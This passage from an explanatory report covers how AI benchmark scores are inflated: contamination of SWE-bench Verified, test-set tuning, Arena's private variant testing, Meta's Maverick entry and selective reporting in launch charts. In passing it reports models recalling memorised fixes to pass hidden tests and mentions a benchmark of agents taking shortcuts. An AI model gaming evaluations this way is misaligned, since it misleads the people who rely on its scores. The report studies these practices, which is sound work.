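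Disguised tasks might simply be harder, so Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation only weakly, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

The drops also reflect both memorised repairs and ordinary familiarity with the software. In one Django task, a model needed 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the invented ones, but submitted the same repair both times. The invented names evidently made the code harder to navigate, but a model that had memorised only the answer would have failed. The table is therefore better read as an estimate of how much worse these models do on unfamiliar software than as a measure of cheating.

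### SWE-bench Verified: from OpenAI's selection to its withdrawal

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to judge how well its models could work on their own, but worried that faulty tasks would make them look less capable than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI and the benchmark's creators dealt with this. Three programmers reviewed each task in a sample, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of them found a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI chose the final 500 tasks from the rest.

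OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 16% on the original SWE-bench. Part of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed. Removing them would have helped any capable model, so the increase is not a sign that OpenAI favoured its own. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text were likely to have seen the tasks. SWE-bench Verified nevertheless became a standard part of model launches, including OpenAI's.

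Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

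They found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs that differed from the official one in some detail. One test, for example, looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for, such as repairs to three faults when the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

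The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gives 59.4% as the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. The true figure is about 82 of 500 tasks, or 16.4%, plus any faulty ones among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. A programmer who has only the description can't know that the function must be called "get_annotation", but a model that has memorized the official fix can supply the name. OpenAI suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

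If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* gives a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model solved at least 51 of the 82. Either many of the faults did not make the tasks impossible, or the model had learned or guessed what the hidden tests required.

Anthropic argued that contamination did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. According to *SWE-bench*, an outside summary of the model's system card, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the official repair and estimate the probability that the solution was memorized. Anthropic then removed suspicious tasks from the scores of every model in the comparison. This is a sensible check for copied code, but it could easily miss a solution in which the model had memorized only a function's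 name and generated the rest.

### The 15-turn probe

OpenAI also tested whether three models had memorized SWE-bench Verified tasks: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, official fix and tests, and got 15 turns to question the other model, changing its approach to draw out more details. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

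All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or repairs. The most convincing published example is from Gemini, which was given only a task's identification number and produced details of the description and the repair, including the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Most programmers could guess from this that the function should stop early if there is no username. But GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, which is in the official repair but not in the hint.

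Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. The official fix deletes those lines, so they were in the public software before the fix. Claude's answer therefore shows that it had seen the project's code, but not that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered, so readers can't tell which model was the most contaminated. Even with counts, the three would be difficult to compare, because OpenAI acknowledges that they probably differ in ability, and a more capable model may be better at both recalling and guessing. OpenAI also reported no control group of tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often the judges mistake a good guess for a memory. The probe also didn't measure how much remembering tasks raised the models' scores.

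Chen and colleagues later ran a similar test with human judges. They revealed each description piece by piece and noted when a model supplied information it hadn't been given. Every model tested showed signs of contamination on more than 65% of the tasks, and reproduced parts of the repair or the tests on more than 18%. This is good independent support for OpenAI's main finding.

### OpenAI as author, contestant and auditor

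OpenAI selected the tasks, competed on them, and then decided they were no longer good enough. Its conflict of interest is clearest in how it chose what to audit. By reviewing only tasks that o3 struggled with, it was bound to find mostly faults that had lowered its own model's score. It would probably have missed a test that wrongly accepted a bad repair from o3. If Anthropic had audited the tasks that Claude failed, it could have ended up with a different list of faults. An outside evaluator would have done better to review a random sample of tasks, or those that several developers' models failed.

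OpenAI may also have had something to gain from the withdrawal. The Decoder suggests a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make competitors' models look better than they are, especially freely downloadable ones. In its announcement, OpenAI called for more privately written tests, citing its own GDPval as an example. Such tests are harder to leak, but switching to them would replace a benchmark that anyone can run with ones that developers may own.

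On the other hand, OpenAI's findings were embarrassing for the company. They revealed that its own model remembered test answers and that its screening had missed dozens of faulty tasks, and they cast doubt on scores it had used to promote its products. Much of the evidence is also easy to check because the tasks, tests and official repairs are public. For example, anyone can confirm that the name "get_annotation" is missing from the task description.

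OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). That audit did look for tests that were too lax. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This suggests that the problem was real, though the two audits counted somewhat different faults.

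The case for retiring SWE-bench Verified is therefore strong, even though it came from an interested party. OpenAI's broader claim, that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming, goes further than its evidence, which showed that models remembered some tasks but not that memory accounted for the gains. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still solved two-thirds of the disguised tasks, and its lead over GPT-5.1 was larger than on the originals.

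## How can a developer tune a model to a test it never trained on?

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data and still inflate a model's score by using the test's results to choose between versions of the model. This practice, called test-set tuning, can have a trivial or large effect, depending on how many questions the test has, how many versions the developer tries and how much those versions differ.

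### The best of 20 equally good models

Training produces many candidates for release, including checkpoints, which are copies the developer saves at different points in training. Suppose that Halden, the invented developer from earlier, has 20 equally good checkpoints of Halden 3. Each would solve 75% of an endless supply of tasks like RepoMend's. On RepoMend's actual 500 tasks, some will score above 75% and others below it, purely by chance. If Halden publishes the highest score, that score will on average be about

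true score + SE × m(N)

where SE is the standard error and m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here the standard error is 1.94 points and m(20) is 1.87, so the luck comes to 3.6 points. Halden would announce about 78.6%, and its model would look better than a competitor's that really solves 77% and took the test once.

The calculation assumes that each checkpoint's luck is independent of the others', but similar models tend to fail the same tasks. If r is the correlation between their results, the luck is multiplied by √(1 − r). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 models that label photographs. On average, a pair of models was both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.6, and checkpoints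 from a single training run are probably more alike.

| Equally good versions tested | Points of luck if independent | If the correlation is 0.6 | If the correlation is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Real checkpoints usually differ in ability too, so choosing by score does some good. If the true abilities of Halden's 20 checkpoints had a standard deviation of 2 points, and their luck were independent, the winner would score about 5.2 points above the average. About 2.7 of those points would be real and 2.5 would be luck. Halden would be right to release the winner, but publishing that score would be wrong because it includes the luck. Running the winner once on fresh tasks of the same kind would remove the luck and keep the improvement.

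### How scores leak answers

A developer can do better than pick the luckiest version, because every score contains a little information about the answers. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 500 true-or-false questions, and can hand in 200 answer sheets and see the total for each. If they fill in the sheets at random, the best one will get about 56%.

But the guesser can also take every sheet that scored below half and reverse all its answers, so that it scores above half. The guesser then answers each question by majority vote among the 200 sheets. This combined sheet will get about 69%, although the guesser has never seen the correct answers.

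Keeping every change that raised the score and dropping every change that lowered it has an effect similar to building a model from random guesses. Mania and colleagues describe how quickly the error in the scores can grow. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them all on n questions, the error is on the order of √(log k / n). If each new model can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach √(k / n). Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies the error by only 1.7 when the models are fixed in advance, but by up to 10 when they are not.

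A developer can tune a model to a test even when the answers are hidden, because the total scores are enough to guide the tuning. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents take shortcuts, therefore distinguishes repeated scoring on one held-out set from leaks through the training data.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

ImageNet's organisers held a regular contest in labelling photographs. Teams could send their results to a scoring server at most twice a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015. The limit would have allowed fewer than 50 submissions. The team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

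That May, Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to AIwire (2015). The test had 100,000 images, according to HotHardware's *Baidu Fesses Up To Cheating In Global Supercomputer Competition*, so the standard error was about 0.07 percentage points. Picking the best score from 200 equally good entries would have lowered the error rate by 0.18 points if the chance variation in their scores had been independent, or by 0.06 if it had a correlation of 0.9. Baidu led Google by 0.22 points, so chance could explain between a quarter and most of the lead. It can't explain most of Baidu's improvement from an earlier entry's error rate of 5.98%.

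The organisers were also concerned that Baidu could have used the test scores to decide which methods to develop further. Any later entry built on those methods would have benefited too, so the organisers asked the team not to take part for 12 months. Ren Wu of Baidu apologised for "this mistake".

The organisers could catch Baidu because every submission went through their server, but a developer with its own copy of a public benchmark can run it 200 times in a week without anyone else knowing.

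### ImageNet held up better than feared

Even researchers who followed the rules had spent years choosing their methods by the same ImageNet scores. To see how much this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure to build a new test of 10,000 photographs. They also built a new 2,000-image test for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test.

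The better models, which were generally also the later ones, lost less accuracy on the new tests. This suggests that tuning did not cause the drops. If it had, later models should have lost the most, because their makers had had more time to adapt them to the old tests. The best CIFAR-10 model fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell by 12.5. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Using only the easiest new photographs almost restored the old ImageNet scores.

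*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy. Recht's team had matched new photographs to old ones by how often human annotators accepted the label. Those rates were noisy, so some photographs looked easier than they were, much as the luckiest checkpoint looks better than it is. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points unexplained. Tuning may have caused some of the remaining drop, but so may other differences between the tests.

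Tuning did so little harm partly because the models were similar and partly because the test was large. Mania and colleagues calculated that, even without allowing for the models' similarity, a test of 50,000 images can score more than 257,000 models fixed in advance and probably get every score right to within a percentage point. Tests of language models are often far smaller. At the same accuracy, the standard error is ten times as large with 500 questions as with 50,000 images, and about 35 times as large with the 41 private problems of FrontierMath's revised Tier 4. ImageNet's good record is therefore weak evidence that tuning is harmless on these smaller tests.

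### Practising on look-alike tasks

A developer can even tune a model to a test without running it. Halden could hire programmers to write 10,000 tasks in RepoMend's style, with similar software, wording and automatic checks, and train Halden 3 on those. The model would probably get better at repairing software in general, but also at RepoMend in particular, for example by learning where the checks expect it to save files. Its score on RepoMend's held-out tasks would also rise, because they have the same format. A held-out set can therefore reveal memorised answers but miss this kind of practice.

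*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested how much such familiarity matters. Fine-tuned models beat their base models by an average of 27% on reasoning benchmarks, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers gave all the models the same practice on the task before scoring them. A base model with this practice matched the average of its fine-tuned versions and beat several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output, kept its lead, so at least some fine-tuning had improved reasoning itself.

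Practice on similar tasks makes a model more useful to customers whose work resembles the test, but the score can mislead buyers who take it as a sign of general ability. Scores on other benchmarks help show whether the improvement extends beyond the test. Cognition's SWE-2, for example, gained about as much on other companies' coding tests as on Cognition's own.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

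Arena, known as LMArena in 2025, seems well protected against tuning because it has no fixed list of questions. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores that predict how often one model will beat another. As *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) sets out, the probability that model A beats model B is

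1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6%.

Arena calculates all the scores together, using the Bradley-Terry model, so that their predictions best fit the votes. A win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one, and the method can rank two models that have never been compared directly. Arena also corrects for some of its voters' habits. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it allows for a tendency to prefer the answer on the left in votes from one newer source.

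A few votes can decide which of two close models comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) describes a set of Arena votes in which removing two, or 0.003% of the total, put a different model at the top. An advantage too small for users to notice can therefore bring a developer the publicity of ranking first.

### The Maverick that nobody could download

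In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised an Arena score of 1417, just below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers soon noticed that the model on Arena differed from the one Meta had released. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had entered a version optimised for conversation and labelled it "experimental" without explaining that the score did not apply to the downloadable model.

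The experimental version ranked second. The released model came 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder adds that many models' scores were close together, so the fall in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed that it gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Arena's style control setting is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting. With it switched on, the experimental version fell only to fifth, so voters probably liked more about its answers than their length and formatting.

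Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", though Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. The denial may well be true, since a company can tune a model to please Arena's voters without training on a test set.

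Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he said he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the original Llama.

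### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many more model versions on Arena than the one it advertised. They combined data on 2 million contests and examined 243 models from 42 developers. To find private variants, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it.

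They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic groups. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months also included a major Meta launch, so other companies may test more variants at other times.

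Meta could see how each variant scored and release whichever it liked. Singh and colleagues couldn't see those scores, so they tried to estimate the benefit with a simulation and an experiment. The simulation's results are confusing because the paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

For the experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but Singh and colleagues describe the figures as the extremes of the scores the two versions obtained, and using extremes would tend to widen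 the gap.

Private testing also gives a developer examples of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of contests its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI. Entering more variants brings in more data, and Arena also showed some companies' models more often. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests in a day, compared with up to 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka.

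Training on these prompts is useful because users repeat one another. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of Arena data in the training data. GPT-4o judged each copy against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. Singh and colleagues also ran the multiple-choice test MMLU.

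| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge declined slightly. A leading developer would probably gain less, since it already has plenty of its own users' conversations to train on. But the result fits look-alike practice, in which a model improves at one kind of test without becoming more capable overall.

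Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena retired models. By their count, it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. This can distort the scores because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but was retired early would keep a score based mostly on English. The retirements affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones, a modest difference.

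Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that Arena seldom showed one of Cohere's models. This was a reason to check their claims carefully, and Arena disputed many of them.

### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 variants, but it denied that private testing was secret or reserved for favoured companies. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could enter as many variants as LMArena had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

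That is a good answer to the charge of favouritism but a weaker one to the charge of secrecy. Arena's promise to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test several variants suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues suspected that academic groups didn't know they could do so.

Arena also objected that open models made up 40.9% of its contests, not the 8.8% it believed the paper had claimed. The two sides differed mostly in what they counted as open. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts private. Together, these make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

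Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a sensible reason, but the practice still gives more data to the companies that are already ahead.

Arena pointed out that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen this test, ArenaHard, because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for one trained on Arena data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how much the data would raise a model's Arena score.

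Arena dismissed the test with identical models because the two scores were within each other's margins of error. They were, so the 17-point gap is not evidence that Arena measured badly. But Singh and colleagues were arguing that a developer who can choose between two such scores will pick the higher one.

Arena's most important objection was to the estimated size of the benefit. It called the simulated spread of scores arbitrary and ran its own simulation based on real votes. Testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by only about 11 points, and the gain shrank towards zero as new votes arrived after release.

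### New votes remove luck but keep voters' tastes

Arena's figure for luck is plausible. A model with 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. By the best-of-N formula, the luckiest of 50 equal models would gain about 14 points, and the luckiest of 27 about 13. Either gain could move a model up several places, but it corresponds to winning only about 52% of votes against an equally good rival.

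Picking the best of 10 variants would gain a developer 100 points only if the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. The smaller claimed gain, 50 points from 20 variants, would require a standard deviation of about 27. Luck produces only about 6, so the rest would have to come from lasting differences between the variants. Arena makes this objection in *Feedback on Figure 7*, and adds that such differences are no problem because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

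Arena's own research suggests that the model voters like best is not always the best model. Arena's *Sentiment Control* found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate that normally goes with a 100-point lead. Part of that may be because better models also tend to give more positive answers. But when Arena controlled for tone, emojis and formatting, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7, whose answers are more restrained, rose.

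*VibeCheck* (2024) found something similar with Meta's earlier Llama 3. The model scored about as well on Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on conventional tests such as MMLU. Llama 3's answers were funnier, more heavily formatted and less focused on ethics, all of which Arena's voters tended to prefer.

Suppose that Halden enters 27 variants that are equally accurate but differ in tone, and that voters' lasting preferences make the variants' scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the top variant will score about 42 points above the average, with about 38 of those points coming from its tone and 4 from luck. New votes will remove the 4 points of luck but not the 38 from tone, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

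A high Arena score shows that Arena's voters like a model's answers. This is useful to a company building a friendly chatbot, but it is a poor guide for somebody who wants correct answers about tax law. Developers can test many variants before release, so they can find out which tone those voters prefer.

### Arena's rules now

In May 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stayed until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release (LMArena, 2025). In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for every model that had been tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*).

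Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address what Meta did with Maverick. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the result. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

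Developers can still enter several variants in Arena, see the results privately and withdraw any variants they don't want. Arena sets no fixed limit on the number, although Singh and colleagues had suggested a maximum of three at a time. It also still gives developers conversations from these tests to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more variants can collect more conversations.

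The "preliminary" label addresses lucky scores, but the luck fades only gradually if the old votes still count. A model that gained 11 points by luck from 3,000 private votes would still have about 5.5 of those points after 3,000 new votes. Arena could remove the luck at once by counting only votes cast after the release.

The paper's main recommendation was to publish the scores of withdrawn variants, but the rules do not require Arena or the developer to do this. The programmer Simon Willison had made a similar request in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). He wanted a footnote beside the leading model listing the number of variants its developer had tried and the scores of those it didn't release. The number alone would let readers estimate how much of the model's score was due to luck, and the scores would show how much the developer had gained by choosing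 which variant to release.

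## How do developers run the tests and choose which results to publish?

Arena runs its own contests, but developers run many of the tests in their launch announcements themselves, using questions that others wrote. They choose the settings beforehand and decide afterwards which results to publish. Either choice can add several points to a score without breaking the benchmark's rules.

### One model, three scores

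When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified. In the notes under the announcement, it also reported scores of 78.2% when the model could take in up to a million tokens of text at once, and 82.0% in what Anthropic calls its "high compute" setting.

In that setting, the model makes several attempts at each task in parallel. Anthropic's software discards any attempt that breaks the project's visible tests, and a separate scoring model picks one of the rest. Neither step uses the hidden tests that decide the final mark, so this isn't cheating. But the scoring model is internal to Anthropic, and a customer who asks Claude once to fix a bug gets one attempt.

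The launch chart showed scores with and without parallel attempts for Claude models, but only one score for each competitor. Kellogg (2025) lists the numbers in *Bluesky Thread*. Parallel attempts raised the older Claude Sonnet 4 by 7.5 points, from 72.7% to 80.2%, while replacing it with Sonnet 4.5 raised the single-attempt score by only 4.5 points. Sonnet 4.5's tallest bar was 7.5 points above that of the best competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex (74.5%), but its lead without parallel attempts was 2.7 points. Anthropic marked the higher scores with an asterisk, and its model came first either way.

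Anthropic got even the plain 77.2% with an addition to the prompt, which told the model to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests first. According to *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, published a month earlier, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt stressing that it should check its solutions thoroughly, and the same prompt did not help the older o3.

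Anthropic went further on τ2-bench, in which the model plays a customer service agent and another model plays the customer. It added instructions to address the "known failure modes" Claude showed with the standard prompt. In the telecom part, it also changed the simulated customer's prompt, because the customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. The change to the customer's prompt may only have fixed a fault in the test, but the added instructions are a form of test-set tuning, because somebody studied how Claude failed and wrote them to prevent it. A competitor running the standard prompt would not have had that advantage.

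### The 23 missing tasks

Leaving tasks out can also change which model comes first. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which seemed to put GPT-5 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at 74.5%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI then added a note to its chart that the score covered 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and that observers began asking which 23 were missing.

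OpenAI said the missing tasks did not run reliably on its computers. It fixed the problem within weeks and began reporting on all 500, according to its *Introducing upgrades to Codex*. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's score after the change as 72.8%. That put it 1.7 points behind Opus 4.1 instead of 0.4 ahead.

The drop is about what we would expect from the arithmetic. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means GPT-5 solved about 357, and 72.8% of 500 is 364. If nothing else changed, it solved only about 7 of the 23 restored tasks. Neither the lead nor the deficit is larger than the standard error of a single score, which is about 2 points, so the two models were too close to separate on this test, even though a launch chart ranks them.

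OpenAI had handled the same gap better with GPT-4.1, earlier in 2025. It reported a score of 54.6% and stated that the score would be 52.1% if the 23 omitted tasks counted as failures. This one-sentence disclosure gives readers a lower limit.

Omitting tasks doesn't always change a score much. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and calculates that omitting them would change GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard by a tenth of a point. It also leaves out the same 16 for every model, which distorts comparisons much less than when one developer leaves out 23 tasks and another leaves out none.

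### How the set-up changed between releases

A company's scores for its own successive models can be hard to compare too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI changed how they ran SWE-bench Verified several times:

| Model | Tasks counted | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Three tools, including one for planning |
| Claude 4 models | 500 | No planning tool; extended reasoning off |
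| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | Two tools; reasoning on; average of 10 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 runs |
| GPT-4o | 500 | Agentless, the best open-source harness OpenAI tried |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 477 | OpenAI's own prompts |
| GPT-5-Codex | 500 | Missing tasks restored |

Some of these changes are harmless. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score steadier but doesn't push it up or down. Switching on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering, usually raises the score. If a company does this between two releases, part of the improvement on its chart comes from the setting, and the chart doesn't show how much.

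Developers can have ordinary reasons for changing a test's set-up. Engineers fix broken tasks, new models need different tools, and a run that fails in the last week before a launch may leave only five usable results out of ten. But each change gives the developer another choice to make after seeing some scores. Reporting old and new models under the same settings would solve most of the problem, though developers would have to run the old models again.

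### Where competitors' scores come from

To show that its model beats others, a developer can copy the other models' published scores or run the tests itself. For its Sonnet 4.5 comparisons, Anthropic mostly copied scores from OpenAI's announcements and Google's website. On Terminal-Bench, the Claude and OpenAI scores came from a harness called Terminus 2, while Gemini's came from the older Terminus 1, so the difference in harness may explain part of the gap between Claude and Gemini. For a test of financial analysis, Anthropic used scores that an outside firm, Vals AI, had produced for every model.

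Developers often copy their competitors' scores from other reports instead of rerunning the tests. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of these scores, and in 8 they had rerun every model under one set-up. Only 8 reports included any evaluation by a third party. The study used two language models to read the reports, a third to settle disagreements, and a script to check that each quotation existed. Individual entries could therefore be wrong, but a few mistakes would not close the gap between 22 and 8.

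Rerunning every model on the same harness is not necessarily fairer, since a harness designed for Halden 3 can favour it. When a score is copied, the competitor has at least chosen settings that suited its own model. The most informative table would give both the copied and the rerun scores, but that doubles the work, and the developer would be paying for tests that might make its competitor look better.

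### Do outsiders get the same results?

On a simple test, they mostly do. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Epoch AI compared the scores that developers had published for their best models with the scores it got when it ran the models itself:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
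| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But the comparison could not have detected a small overstatement. Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so a developer's figure had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Six of the seven developers' figures are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. That difference is too small to mislead many buyers, and it could be due to luck or to developers knowing which settings suit their own models.

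Larger gaps occurred on the same test with earlier models. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to settings that testers often don't publish, such as the prompt. Newer reasoning models seem less sensitive to these settings. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of the answers for OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than they vary between repeats with the same settings.

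Smaller developers' figures also held up fairly well in *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on building a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. The paper retested four competing models under a single set of settings. Across 18 comparisons with the published scores, the median difference was about 2 points. Two differences were about 13 points, both on programming tests, where the models' makers had used other ways of generating the answers or cleaning them up before marking. All four models scored lower on HumanEval than their makers had reported, with Dream-7B scoring 44.5% instead of 57.9%. The researchers were comparing these models with their own, so they had little reason to search for settings that would help the competing models.

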